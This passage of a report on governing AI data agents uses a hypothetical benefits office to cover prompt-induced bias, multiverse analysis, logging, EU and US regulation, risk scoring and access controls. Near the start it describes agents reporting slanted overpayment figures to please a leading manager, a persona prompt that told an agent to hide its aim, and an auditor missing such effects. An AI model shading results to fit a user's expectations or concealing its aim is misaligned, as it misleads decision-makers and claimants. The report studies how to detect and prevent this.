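If the head asks neutrally how much the office overpaid, the agent might count everything and report $550,000, up 10%. A manager might instead write, "Claimants are hiding income and overpayments are soaring. How bad is it?" The agent could then reasonably leave out the office's own errors, since the question is about claimants, and report $500,000, up 16%. A manager who doubts that overpayments rose at all might prompt the agent to leave out estimated cases as unproven and appeals as unsettled. The total would then be $340,000, down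 8%.

The arithmetic is correct each time, and a reviewer who checked the query against the records would find nothing wrong. One leading question may not shift the result this far, since beliefs had a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' tests. The risk is greater if the manager keeps rejecting drafts and asking the agent to look again, because each attempt is another chance to find a definition that gives the expected answer.

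### Deciding on the analysis in advance

The office could define an overpayment before anyone sees the quarter's figures. If the definition includes all confirmed cases, including appeals and office errors, and excludes estimates, the total is $400,000 in both quarters. Then the wording of the manager's question no longer affects which cases count.

Fixing the estimand leaves other choices open. Bertran and colleagues fixed it in all their runs, and the results still varied widely. Miao and colleagues repeated their immigration test with one prescribed measure of immigration and one of welfare support, and found similar gaps between agents with opposing beliefs. At the benefits office, the agent would still have to decide how to treat blank income fields and which covariates to use when explaining a change.

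A full specification narrows the range of results further. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result. This was a single test, and although it shows that a detailed specification makes results consistent, it doesn't show that they are correct. If the office chose a poor specification, its agent would repeat the same flaw every quarter.

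Specifying the analysis in advance suits the overpayment report because the office can write the rules once and use them every quarter. The rules should cover choices that affect the answer, such as definitions, exclusions, covariates and the statistical test. They needn't specify every command, and OpenAI found that doing so made its own data agent's results worse. If the data require a departure from the rules, the agent can report the result both with and without it.

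An analysis to answer "why has the sum gone up?" is harder to specify in advance, because the analyst may not know which explanations are worth testing before seeing the data. The office could let the agent explore an earlier quarter, write down the analysis it intends to use, and then apply that analysis to the new quarter.

### Running many specifications

An analyst can run all the reasonable specifications, rather than just one, and report the distribution of results. This is called multiverse analysis, and a chart of the results sorted by size is called a specification curve.

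Of the benefits office's eight specifications, five show a rise, two show a fall and one shows no change. Including or excluding estimated cases matters most. All four specifications that include them show a rise, but only one of the four that exclude them does. Knowing this, the head can ask how reliable the estimates are, which is more useful than arguing over whether the true figure is 16% or −8%.

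Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of a specification drawn at random from the accepted ones, then:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, with the analysis held fixed. The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. For the 16% rise, only one of the eight specifications gives a result at least as high, so m = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. This is the lowest m-value possible with eight specifications.

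For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to collect 4,392 specifications that had passed AI review, and compared them with 897 results from the 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect drawn their specifications at random from the same pool, about 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, which is consistent with selective reporting.

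But a low m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. The value depends on which specifications the agents tried, so an expert who used a better but less common method could get a low one. Miao and colleagues got much the same ranking of the human analyses with a second company's agent, but two models can miss the same methods.

Gao and Xiao screened their specifications more strictly. One agent listed the possible choices for a published study, and another judged which were valid and selected the statistical test before anyone had seen an estimate. A third agent ran the specifications, and a fourth checked its code. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten studies, at a median cost of $56.

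In one study, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. In two other studies, no specification gave a significant result in the published direction.

The share of specifications that agree can also be misleading. In another of the ten studies, 47% of specifications supported the published conclusion. But nearly all of these also showed an "effect" before its supposed cause, so something else probably explained the result.

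A second company's model repeated the whole process and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements were about which statistical test to use. In the fourth, the second model never proposed an important control, and the share of specifications supporting the published conclusion rose from 10% to 46%. A person who knows the subject should therefore check the list of choices before the agent runs the analyses.

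### Logging attempts and disclosing prompts

A log of every analysis tried lets a reviewer see whether the reported one is typical. The log needs the code and result of every attempt, along with the agent's reasons for choosing the final one. The agent's written account isn't enough, because Balaji and colleagues found that AI reports revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the code, and human reports about 53%.

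A standard form could miss important choices. Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in their referee analyses into preset categories, but about a third of the decisions didn't fit any of them.

Logging also has little effect unless someone uses the log. The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study had complete transcripts, and the results still differed between personas. For the overpayment report, a reviewer could count the definitions the agent tried and compare the reported total with the totals from the other definitions. The log has to include sessions the manager abandoned. Otherwise, a manager who starts again after each unwelcome answer can leave a final session that looks like a single, straightforward analysis.

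Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data, but they didn't test whether this would help. Publishing prompts would expose an instruction such as the strong confirmation-seeking persona, which told the agent to hide its aim. It would be less effective against an ordinary leading question, because a reader can't tell from the wording how much the question changed the result. The disclosure would also need to cover the whole conversation, including each request to try again.

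The office could measure a prompt's effect by having the agent repeat the analysis in fresh sessions, with the question worded neutrally and then with the opposite slant. It should run each wording several times, because an agent's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If overpayments rise by 16% under one wording and fall by 8% under another, the office should settle its definition before publishing either figure.

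## Which laws and frameworks apply

Legal duties depend more on what people do with an analysis than on how they produce it. Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country and its agent fits a regression to find which household characteristics are associated with overpayments. If the office used the result to explain a rise in total overpayments, few AI-specific duties would apply. If it used the same regression to rank households for investigation, the agent could count as a high-risk system under EU law, and data protection law could entitle those households to a decision by a person.

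Binding AI law covers only some uses of data agents. For the rest, organisations mostly rely on frameworks that they are free to ignore.

### Frameworks and their legal force

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and can be used in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" covers assessing the risks, and "manage" covers responding to them.

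ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate is evidence that the management process works, but it is not strong evidence that a particular agent joins tables correctly.

Two newer documents deal specifically with agents. IMDA published version 1.5 of its Singapore framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, published in February 2026 by the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, adapts NIST's four functions to agents.

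In September 2026, the UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* for public bodies. It applies the risk processes in the Orange Book, the government's general guide to risk management, to AI projects. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. Its strictest duties cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

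| Document | Legal force | Addressed to | Functions | Widening authority gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 | Voluntary | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Govern, map, measure, manage | No stages for agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Risk and impact assessment, controls, monitoring, internal audit | No stages for agents |
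| IMDA framework 1.5 | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Risk assessment, access limits, human checkpoints, testing, monitoring, user training | Recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring |
| Berkeley profile | Voluntary | Developers and deployers of agents | NIST's four functions, adapted to agents | Links oversight to the agent's degree of autonomy |
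| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Guidance | UK government departments and other public bodies | Risk identification, assessment, treatment, monitoring and reporting | Suggests reassessing risks after alpha and beta (early test) releases |
| M-25-21 | Binding | US federal agencies | For high-impact AI: testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight, appeals | Allows limited pilots before the full duties apply |

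M-25-21 is the only binding document in the table, but it doesn't bind a city benefits office. The office could still apply M-25-21's test of whether the agent's output is a principal basis for a decision. That test separates the flags in task D from most of the staff queries in task A.

IMDA gives the most direct advice on gradual change, reasoning that organisations can't foresee every risk before an agent starts work. But a gradual rollout doesn't necessarily widen an agent's authority. If the benefits office lets 50 employees use the agent instead of five, and a person still approves every result, more people depend on the agent, but it isn't allowed to do anything new without approval. The same is true of moving from an alpha to a beta release. Both are good times to reassess risks, but the office still has to decide separately what the agent may do on its own.

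NIST is revising its framework, and in August 2026 it still listed version 1.0 as current. The changes the White House has requested concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have little bearing on data agents. Separately, NIST has proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, and in October 2026 it published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record of actions that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, much as this report separates action-space from autonomy. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

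### When the EU treats an agent as high-risk

Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act places on users of AI apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, policing and essential services. Point 5(a), the entry most relevant to a benefits office, covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Unlike the entry on credit scoring, it has no exception for detecting financial fraud.

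A listed system can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
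- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, give examples close to a data agent's work. They list detecting duplicate applications as a narrow procedural task, and searching files and linking data to other sources as preparatory tasks.

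These examples fit poorly with how errors spread in data analysis. Suppose a caseworker decides a household's eligibility using a table that the agent has cleaned. If the agent replaced a blank income field with zero, it may have decided the case before the caseworker saw it. Under the wording of Article 6(3), a preparatory task appears to qualify for the exemption, but it is hard to argue that this one doesn't materially influence the outcome. An office that relies on the exemption should therefore check which cleaning choices can change a household's result.

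The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Estimating from past claims which applicants are hiding income is profiling, but finding two copies of the same application probably isn't.

A provider that considers its listed system exempt must document its reasons before putting the system on the market or into service. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A benefits office that buys an eligibility tool is normally only a deployer, while one that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

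A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, this happens when an organisation changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Such a change would usually take a development project with conventional software, but a manager might repurpose a data agent just by writing a new standing instruction, such as "rank these households by likelihood of fraud". The organisation would then take on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management, for a system whose underlying model it didn't build.

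Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has also banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Benefit fraud is often a crime, so a model that flags people for their age, family type and neighbourhood is more likely to fall under the ban than one that finds a payslip contradicting a declared income.

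### What the high-risk duties require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. If task D produced only a list of names, an investigator would have little basis for rejecting any of them, so the agent would need to show the records and calculations behind each flag.

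Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The office would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk
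- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them

"Authority" here means the overseer is able to act on a concern. An analyst who can comment on a list of flagged households but can't stop it from reaching investigators doesn't meet the requirement.

Article 27 also requires an impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. For task D, the office would describe how and how often it uses the flags, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, who oversees the agent, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act and update the assessment if any of these facts changed.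 Giving the agent more authority would probably count as a change because it alters human oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The 2028 date doesn't apply to a benefits office. The postponement doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

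### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office would usually need to rely on such a law, because claimants who depend on a payment can't freely refuse consent.

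The office may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, because the EU's Court of Justice limited that option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision.

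The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that an automated score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the person could be left without protection, because the lender may not know how the agency produced the score and the agency can say that the lender made the decision.

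The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". Suppose the agent flags 40 households in a month and the office suspends payments to 39 of them (again, invented figures). This could mean that staff approve whatever the agent proposes, or that they examined each case and the agent was nearly always right. To tell which, the office would need evidence of what staff checked and whether they reject flags that are wrong.

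The ruling's reach beyond credit is also uncertain. It concerned a score that one company sent to another, whereas the benefits office would produce and use its own flags. The gap in protection is smaller here because the office can't blame an outside agency. But the broader reasoning still fits: an automated result can be the real decision even if a person formally acts on it later.

### Tasks A to D under EU law

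If the benefits office were in an EU country, its four tasks would probably fall under the law as follows.

| Task | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A: staff queries | Outside Annex III for questions about totals; possibly high-risk for questions about one household's eligibility | Unlikely to apply, unless staff rely heavily on the answer to decide a case |
| B: cleaning and joining | Outside Annex III if the data serve only statistics; probably exempt as procedural or preparatory if they feed decisions | Unlikely to apply to cleaning alone |
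| C: overpayment report | Outside Annex III if it contains only totals | Doesn't apply to totals |
| D: flagging households | Probably high-risk | Applies if a flag largely determines a serious consequence |

It is unclear whether task A is high-risk, because staff can ask the agent almost anything. Answering "How many claims did we receive in May?" is not a high-risk use. But answering "Has this family hidden any income?" involves evaluating a person, and if a caseworker uses the answer to decide on benefits, the agent probably both falls under Annex III and carries out profiling. The office could keep task A out of the high-risk category by limiting the agent to totals and simple record searches. Telling staff to avoid other questions, without restricting the agent, would be a weaker safeguard.

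In task B, finding duplicates and linking records match the Act's own examples of exempt tasks. Estimating a household's missing income, however, produces a new judgement about the household's economic situation. If the estimate is later used in an eligibility decision, it could count as profiling, which would rule out the exemption. Marking the field as missing would be legally safer and would also let the caseworker see the gap.

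The report in task C falls outside Annex III as long as it covers the caseload as a whole. Adding a list of households to reclaim money from would bring it under Annex III, which includes reclaiming benefits among its listed uses. The legal category is a poor guide to the harm an error could do here. A silent error that doubles the total could lead the city to tighten its rules for every claimant, yet none of the high-risk duties would apply to the report. Other GDPR rules still apply to tasks A to C because the agent processes personal data, even when the output doesn't name anyone.

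The case for high-risk status is strongest for task D, because the agent profiles households and its flags can lead the office to revoke or reclaim benefits. The counterargument is that a flag only selects households for investigation and doesn't itself evaluate eligibility. If a court accepted this, task D would fall outside Annex III. The rule on profiling wouldn't change that, because it applies only to systems already on the list. Since the entry on benefits has no exception for fraud detection, the office would be wise to treat task D as high-risk.

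Whether Article 22 applies depends on what happens after a flag. If the office automatically stops payment, the flag is very likely a decision with a significant effect. If an investigator first reviews the file and can close the case without contacting the family, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. An unannounced home visit falls somewhere between these cases, and the SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle whether Article 22 covers it.

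The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so if one agent handles all four tasks, task D could make the whole agent high-risk, including its work on routine queries. A separate agent for task D, with its own instructions, permissions and logs, would make it easier to argue that the high-risk duties apply only to that agent. It would also stop an instruction written for one task from affecting another.

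### US banks and the gap for agents

The scope of US bank regulators' new guidance on model risk depends on the technique used. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), generative and agentic AI are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

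The guidance sets out principles for developing, using, validating and monitoring the models it covers, as well as for governance and vendor products. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that they can still criticize a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

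Banks still need controls when they use agents, despite the exclusion. Under a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, a bank's own risk management and governance determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

The guidance may cover an agent's output even when it doesn't cover the agent. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A regression that an agent writes to forecast loan losses seems to fit that definition, so the bank should validate it like any other model. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as adding up overdue payments. If a faulty join tripled the total, the error would fall outside the guidance, but the bank would still have to manage it as an operational risk.

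In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They don't appear to have issued it as of late November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published. That request mentions agents but concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

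Supervisors have started asking about agents anyway. An October Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), cited unnamed sources who said all three agencies were asking banks how they approve and track agents' actions, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and how staff can shut one down.

On 4 November, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The title comes from a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications.

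National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains that "super intelligence" currently covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence."

The framework measures risk by consequences. The OCC (2026) suggests that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Examiners can consider how serious and reversible an action is, how sensitive the data are, and how much the agent can do alone. They can also check whether a bank has defined an agent's permitted uses and notices when staff use it for anything else.

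The OCC illustrates this with four tiers. Tier 1 is the most critical, so the numbering runs opposite to that of the autonomy scales. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. A data agent that reads customer accounts would therefore seem to belong in a more critical tier, even if an employee approved all its output.

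The tiers don't come with fixed controls or a required scoring formula. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Preparing answers to the framework's questions would still be sensible for a bank, because its examiner may ask them. The framework comes from the OCC alone, so banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have no equivalent document from their own supervisor.

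## Assessing impact and setting limits before use

The benefits office should work out how its agent could harm claimants before giving it access to their records. EU law will require such an assessment for some high-risk uses, but it also helps with tasks those rules don't cover, such as the overpayment report.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, sets out a process in which an organisation first decides when to carry out assessments, what they cover, who is responsible and which uses count as sensitive or restricted. It then performs the assessment, analyses and records the results, obtains approval and reviews the assessment over time. The standard offers guidance and doesn't require certification, according to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary. The standard also encourages organisations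 to sort their systems first to identify which need a full assessment.

### Intended use, people affected and ways to fail

The assessment starts with the intended use. For the benefits agent in task A, "Gives staff totals and finds records, but supplies no evidence for eligibility decisions" is a more useful description than "Answers questions about case records" because it limits what may depend on the answers. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the assessment also covers unintended uses, which matter for a data agent because staff can ask it almost anything.

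The next step is to identify the people affected. In task D, they include the households that the agent flags and the claimants who wait longer because investigators are busy with false leads. The report in task C names nobody, but it can affect every claimant by influencing the city's rules. CMS advises consulting the people affected, including vulnerable groups. Claimants may know things that the office doesn't, for instance that people with irregular wages often report their income late, which an agent could mistake for concealment.

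The office then lists the ways the agent's work could go wrong, including through foreseeable misuse. Each entry should trace a failure from its cause to the resulting harm, because "inaccurate output" is too vague to score or prevent. For example, the agent treats a blank income field as zero, the household receives too much, and the office later demands the money back. The list should also cover a manager who keeps asking the agent until the overpayment total looks right, a cleaning job that overwrites good records, and a report that reveals one family's circumstances.

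### Severity and likelihood

IMDA lists five factors that affect how severe a failure would be:

- how much error the use can tolerate, and how many processes depend on the agent
- whether the agent can read sensitive data, especially if it remembers them between sessions
- whether it can reach outside systems
- whether it can change data or only read them, and how many kinds of action it can take
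- whether people can reverse its actions

Task B rates poorly on this list because the agent changes data that other tasks use. Task D changes no records, but it rates poorly on the first factor because investigators act on the flags. Reversibility also has to cover what people do with the output, because the office can't undo a home visit by deleting the wrong flag that led to it.

To assess likelihood, IMDA considers the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to outside systems, and whether another company supplies or operates the agent. Exposure to outside systems counts toward both impact and likelihood because these systems can spread the damage and expose the agent to attack.

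IMDA reasons that an agent that plans its own work is less predictable and so more likely to make mistakes. But OpenAI found that highly prescriptive instructions made its data agent's results worse. The office could test which approach works better for its tasks by running the agent with detailed instructions and then with freedom to plan, using past months for which it already knows the correct figures. These tests would also show how likely errors are better than the silent-error rates on public benchmarks, which come from different data and often harder questions.

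### How far a decision rests on the agent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge evidence that drug companies produce with AI. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) rates the risk on two factors. "Model influence" is how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. "Decision consequence" is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

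In one of the guidance's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after each dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The overall risk is high because both model influence and consequence are high: the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

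In the second example, a model inspects images of vials to check that they hold the right volume of Drug B. The wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch. This independent check makes model influence low and reduces the overall risk to medium.

The check reduces the agent's influence because it doesn't rely on the model. If an investigator in task D reads only the agent's summary of a household's file, the decision still rests on the agent's evidence. The investigator would need to examine the original payslips and claim forms to reduce that influence.

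The FDA expects stronger evidence for higher-risk models. It also mentions that some risk methods consider how easily people can detect a harm. Ease of detection would be a useful third factor for data agents, because they can make errors that trigger no warning.

The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025, and it still seems to be one. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, called it a draft in February 2026, as does the US health department's listing. The guidance covers evidence about the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs, so a benefits office can use its reasoning but has no duty to follow it.

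### Scores for tasks A to D

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The table applies this method and the FDA's to the benefits office. The scores are invented. Likelihood means the chance of at least one such error in a quarter.

| Task | Error | Impact × likelihood | Influence | Consequence | FDA-style risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
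| A: staff queries | Staff act on a wrong answer | 2 × 5 = 10 | Medium | Low | Low |
| B: cleaning and joining | A cleaning rule gives many households the wrong income | 4 × 3 = 12 | High | High | High |
| C: overpayment report | The total is badly wrong | 4 × 2 = 8 | Low | High | Medium |
| D: flagging households | An investigator visits a family that did nothing wrong | 4 × 5 = 20 | High | High | High |

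Task B is high-risk because other tasks use its output, even though EU law would probably exempt much of this work. The medium rating for task C assumes that the finance team compares the total with its own payment ledger, much as the drug manufacturer measures a sample of vials. The team can use the ledger to confirm how much the office overpaid, but not why the sum rose, so the agent's influence on that explanation would still be high.

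The two methods rank tasks A and C differently. Multiplication puts task A higher because small mistakes are almost certain over a quarter. The FDA's approach puts task C higher because a wrong total could change policy for every claimant. The office should probably spend more effort on task C, since a bad rule would do more harm than many wasted afternoons.

The toolkit's impact scale would suit this office poorly. It rates a cost to citizens below £1,000 as "negligible", but a delay of more than 24 hours in accessing a service as "catastrophic". A family on benefits would probably rather wait two days for a payment than lose £900. The office should write its own scale, with claimants' help.

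### When a rare error is almost certain

The toolkit scores a probability below 5% as 1 ("rare") and one above 80% as 5 ("almost certain"). It doesn't specify whether the probability applies to one use of the system, a month or the system's lifetime.

Suppose each of the benefits agent's analyses has a 1% chance of a serious error. For a single analysis, that is "rare". If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a month's 300 analyses is:

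1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This is "almost certain". With an impact of 4, the same error scores 4 if likelihood is rated per analysis and 20 if it is rated per month. A team could make an agent look safe just by rating it per analysis. A serious error would be "rare" over a month only if it occurred in fewer than about one in 5,800 analyses.

Errors in data work often aren't independent. One misread table might spoil 30 analyses in one month, followed by nine months without errors. The chance of at least one error in any month would then be much lower than 95%, but the average would still be three a month. The office should record both the probability and the average, because clustering doesn't change the average.

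### What multiplying the scores can hide

The scores are ordinal, so an impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the toolkit's scale for financial loss, level 2 starts at £10,000 and level 4 at £200,000, which is 20 times as much.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such scoring can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Both problems can occur with the toolkit's bands:

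| Risk | Score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of losing £5 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | £200,000 |
| 90% chance of losing £5,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 | £4,500 |
| 19% chance of losing £190,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | £36,100 |
| 21% chance of losing £51,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £10,710 |

The ranking itself is wrong in the last two rows, so the usual reply, that the scores only rank risks and a 20 shouldn't be read as twice as bad as a 10, doesn't solve the problem there. It is still a fair defence of using the scores to start a discussion. A team with little data can agree on what to examine first, and a large gap between two people's scores shows that they have different failures in mind.

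The benefits office could keep the scores for a first sort but examine every risk with an impact of 4 or 5 individually, however unlikely it seems. It could also estimate how many errors to expect each quarter and how many households each error would affect. Even rough estimates would be easier to check against experience than a score of 12.

### Controls, remaining risk and the decision

Each control should address a failure on the list. A limit on the number of output rows can catch a join that duplicates payments, and comparing the total with the finance ledger can catch a wrong total. Neither check would reveal that the agent had left out cases under appeal if the ledger also excluded them.

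The toolkit groups responses to risk into avoiding, limiting, transferring and accepting it. One of its examples of transfer is telling users they are responsible for verifying the output. This may change who is blamed, but it won't reduce errors unless users have the time and information to check.

After choosing controls, the office scores each risk again. It should base the new scores on tests of the controls, since a planned check may not work. IMDA warns that some risk will always remain, and that the organisation must decide whether it is tolerable. The toolkit recommends setting the organisation's "risk appetite" first, on a scale from "averse" to "eager" for each type of risk. If managers set it after seeing the scores, they may choose a level that lets the project go ahead.

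IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, made these decisions for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent completes the 60% of requests that are low-risk, such as password resets. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

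This is the company's own account and gives no error rates. Password resets are also easier to check than data analysis, because an employee who still can't log in will complain, while a wrong overpayment total may produce no complaint. The case is still useful because Dayos assessed each kind of task separately and was willing to keep some away from the agent.

Based on the scores above, the benefits office could let the agent answer staff queries directly, but only with totals and record searches. The agent could also propose cleaned data for a person to approve and draft the overpayment report for comparison with the ledger. It could list households for an investigator, but would have no means of suspending payments. The assessment should name the person who approved each decision and give their reasons.

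The office also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment. CMS lists changes in a system's intended use, users, operating environment and applicable law. For a data agent, the triggers should also include:

- a new model or a major update to the existing one
- access to another table, tool or outside system
- a new standing instruction, which can change the intended use without any new software
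- a change to a definition, such as what counts as an overpayment
- a serious error or near miss
- a proposal to let the agent do more without approval

### Limiting what the agent can read

An assessment has little effect if the limits it sets exist only in the agent's instructions. IMDA recommends giving an agent the minimum access it needs and enforcing the limits in the surrounding systems. For example, if the database blocks the agent from deleting tables, they are protected even when the agent misunderstands an instruction not to delete them.

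For tasks A, C and D, the agent can work from a read-only copy of the records, so its mistakes can't damage the originals and a badly written query can't slow down the system that pays claimants. The copy must be recent enough for the task, or the agent might flag a family for failing to send a form that arrived yesterday. Every answer should show the date of the copy it used.

Column permissions hide fields that a task doesn't need. The overpayment report needs amounts, dates and household size, but not names, bank details or medical notes. To join tables without names, the office can replace each household's case number with a code and keep the key elsewhere. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's case studies, similarly gives its payroll agent only reference codes and the reasons for any problems. A secure system holds the employees' salaries and bank details and does the sensitive calculations.

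Row permissions restrict which records the agent can read. A caseworker responsible for the north district shouldn't be able to get records from the south by asking the agent. IMDA suggests that a person should never be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is harder to enforce when the agent serves several people with different permissions, and IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle this poorly. A simple solution is to open a separate session for each request, with the requesting user's permissions, and clear the agent's memory afterwards.

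The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in with an analyst's account, the log can't show which of them ran a query, and blocking the agent also locks out the analyst. IMDA recommends a unique identity linked to a responsible person or department, with a record of whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. The agent's permissions should normally expire at the end of a session or set period. The office could give each task a separate identity, so that the agent can't use its data-cleaning permissions when it works on staff queries.

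These limits can affect accuracy. If row permissions silently remove half of the districts, the agent may report a partial total as if it covered the whole city. The database should therefore send the agent a note of what was withheld, and the agent should include that note in its answer.

### Staging changes to the data

Task B needs write access, but not to the live tables. The office could handle changes in five steps:

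1. The agent writes its cleaned data to a separate staging table.
2. An ordinary program compares the old and new versions, including row counts, totals, blank fields and the number of changed records.
3. A person reviews the differences and approves or rejects them.
4. A program with its own identity replaces the live table in a single operation, so that nobody can read a half-updated version.
5. The office keeps the old version for a fixed period and can restore it.

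Suppose the agent cleans 10,000 household records. Removing duplicates should leave no more than 10,000 rows, so a result with 14,000 rows would fail at step 2. The program could also stop any job that changes more than 3% of incomes. A smaller error, such as 50 blank incomes replaced with zero, might pass both checks, so the reviewer should see a sample of the changed records as well as the totals.

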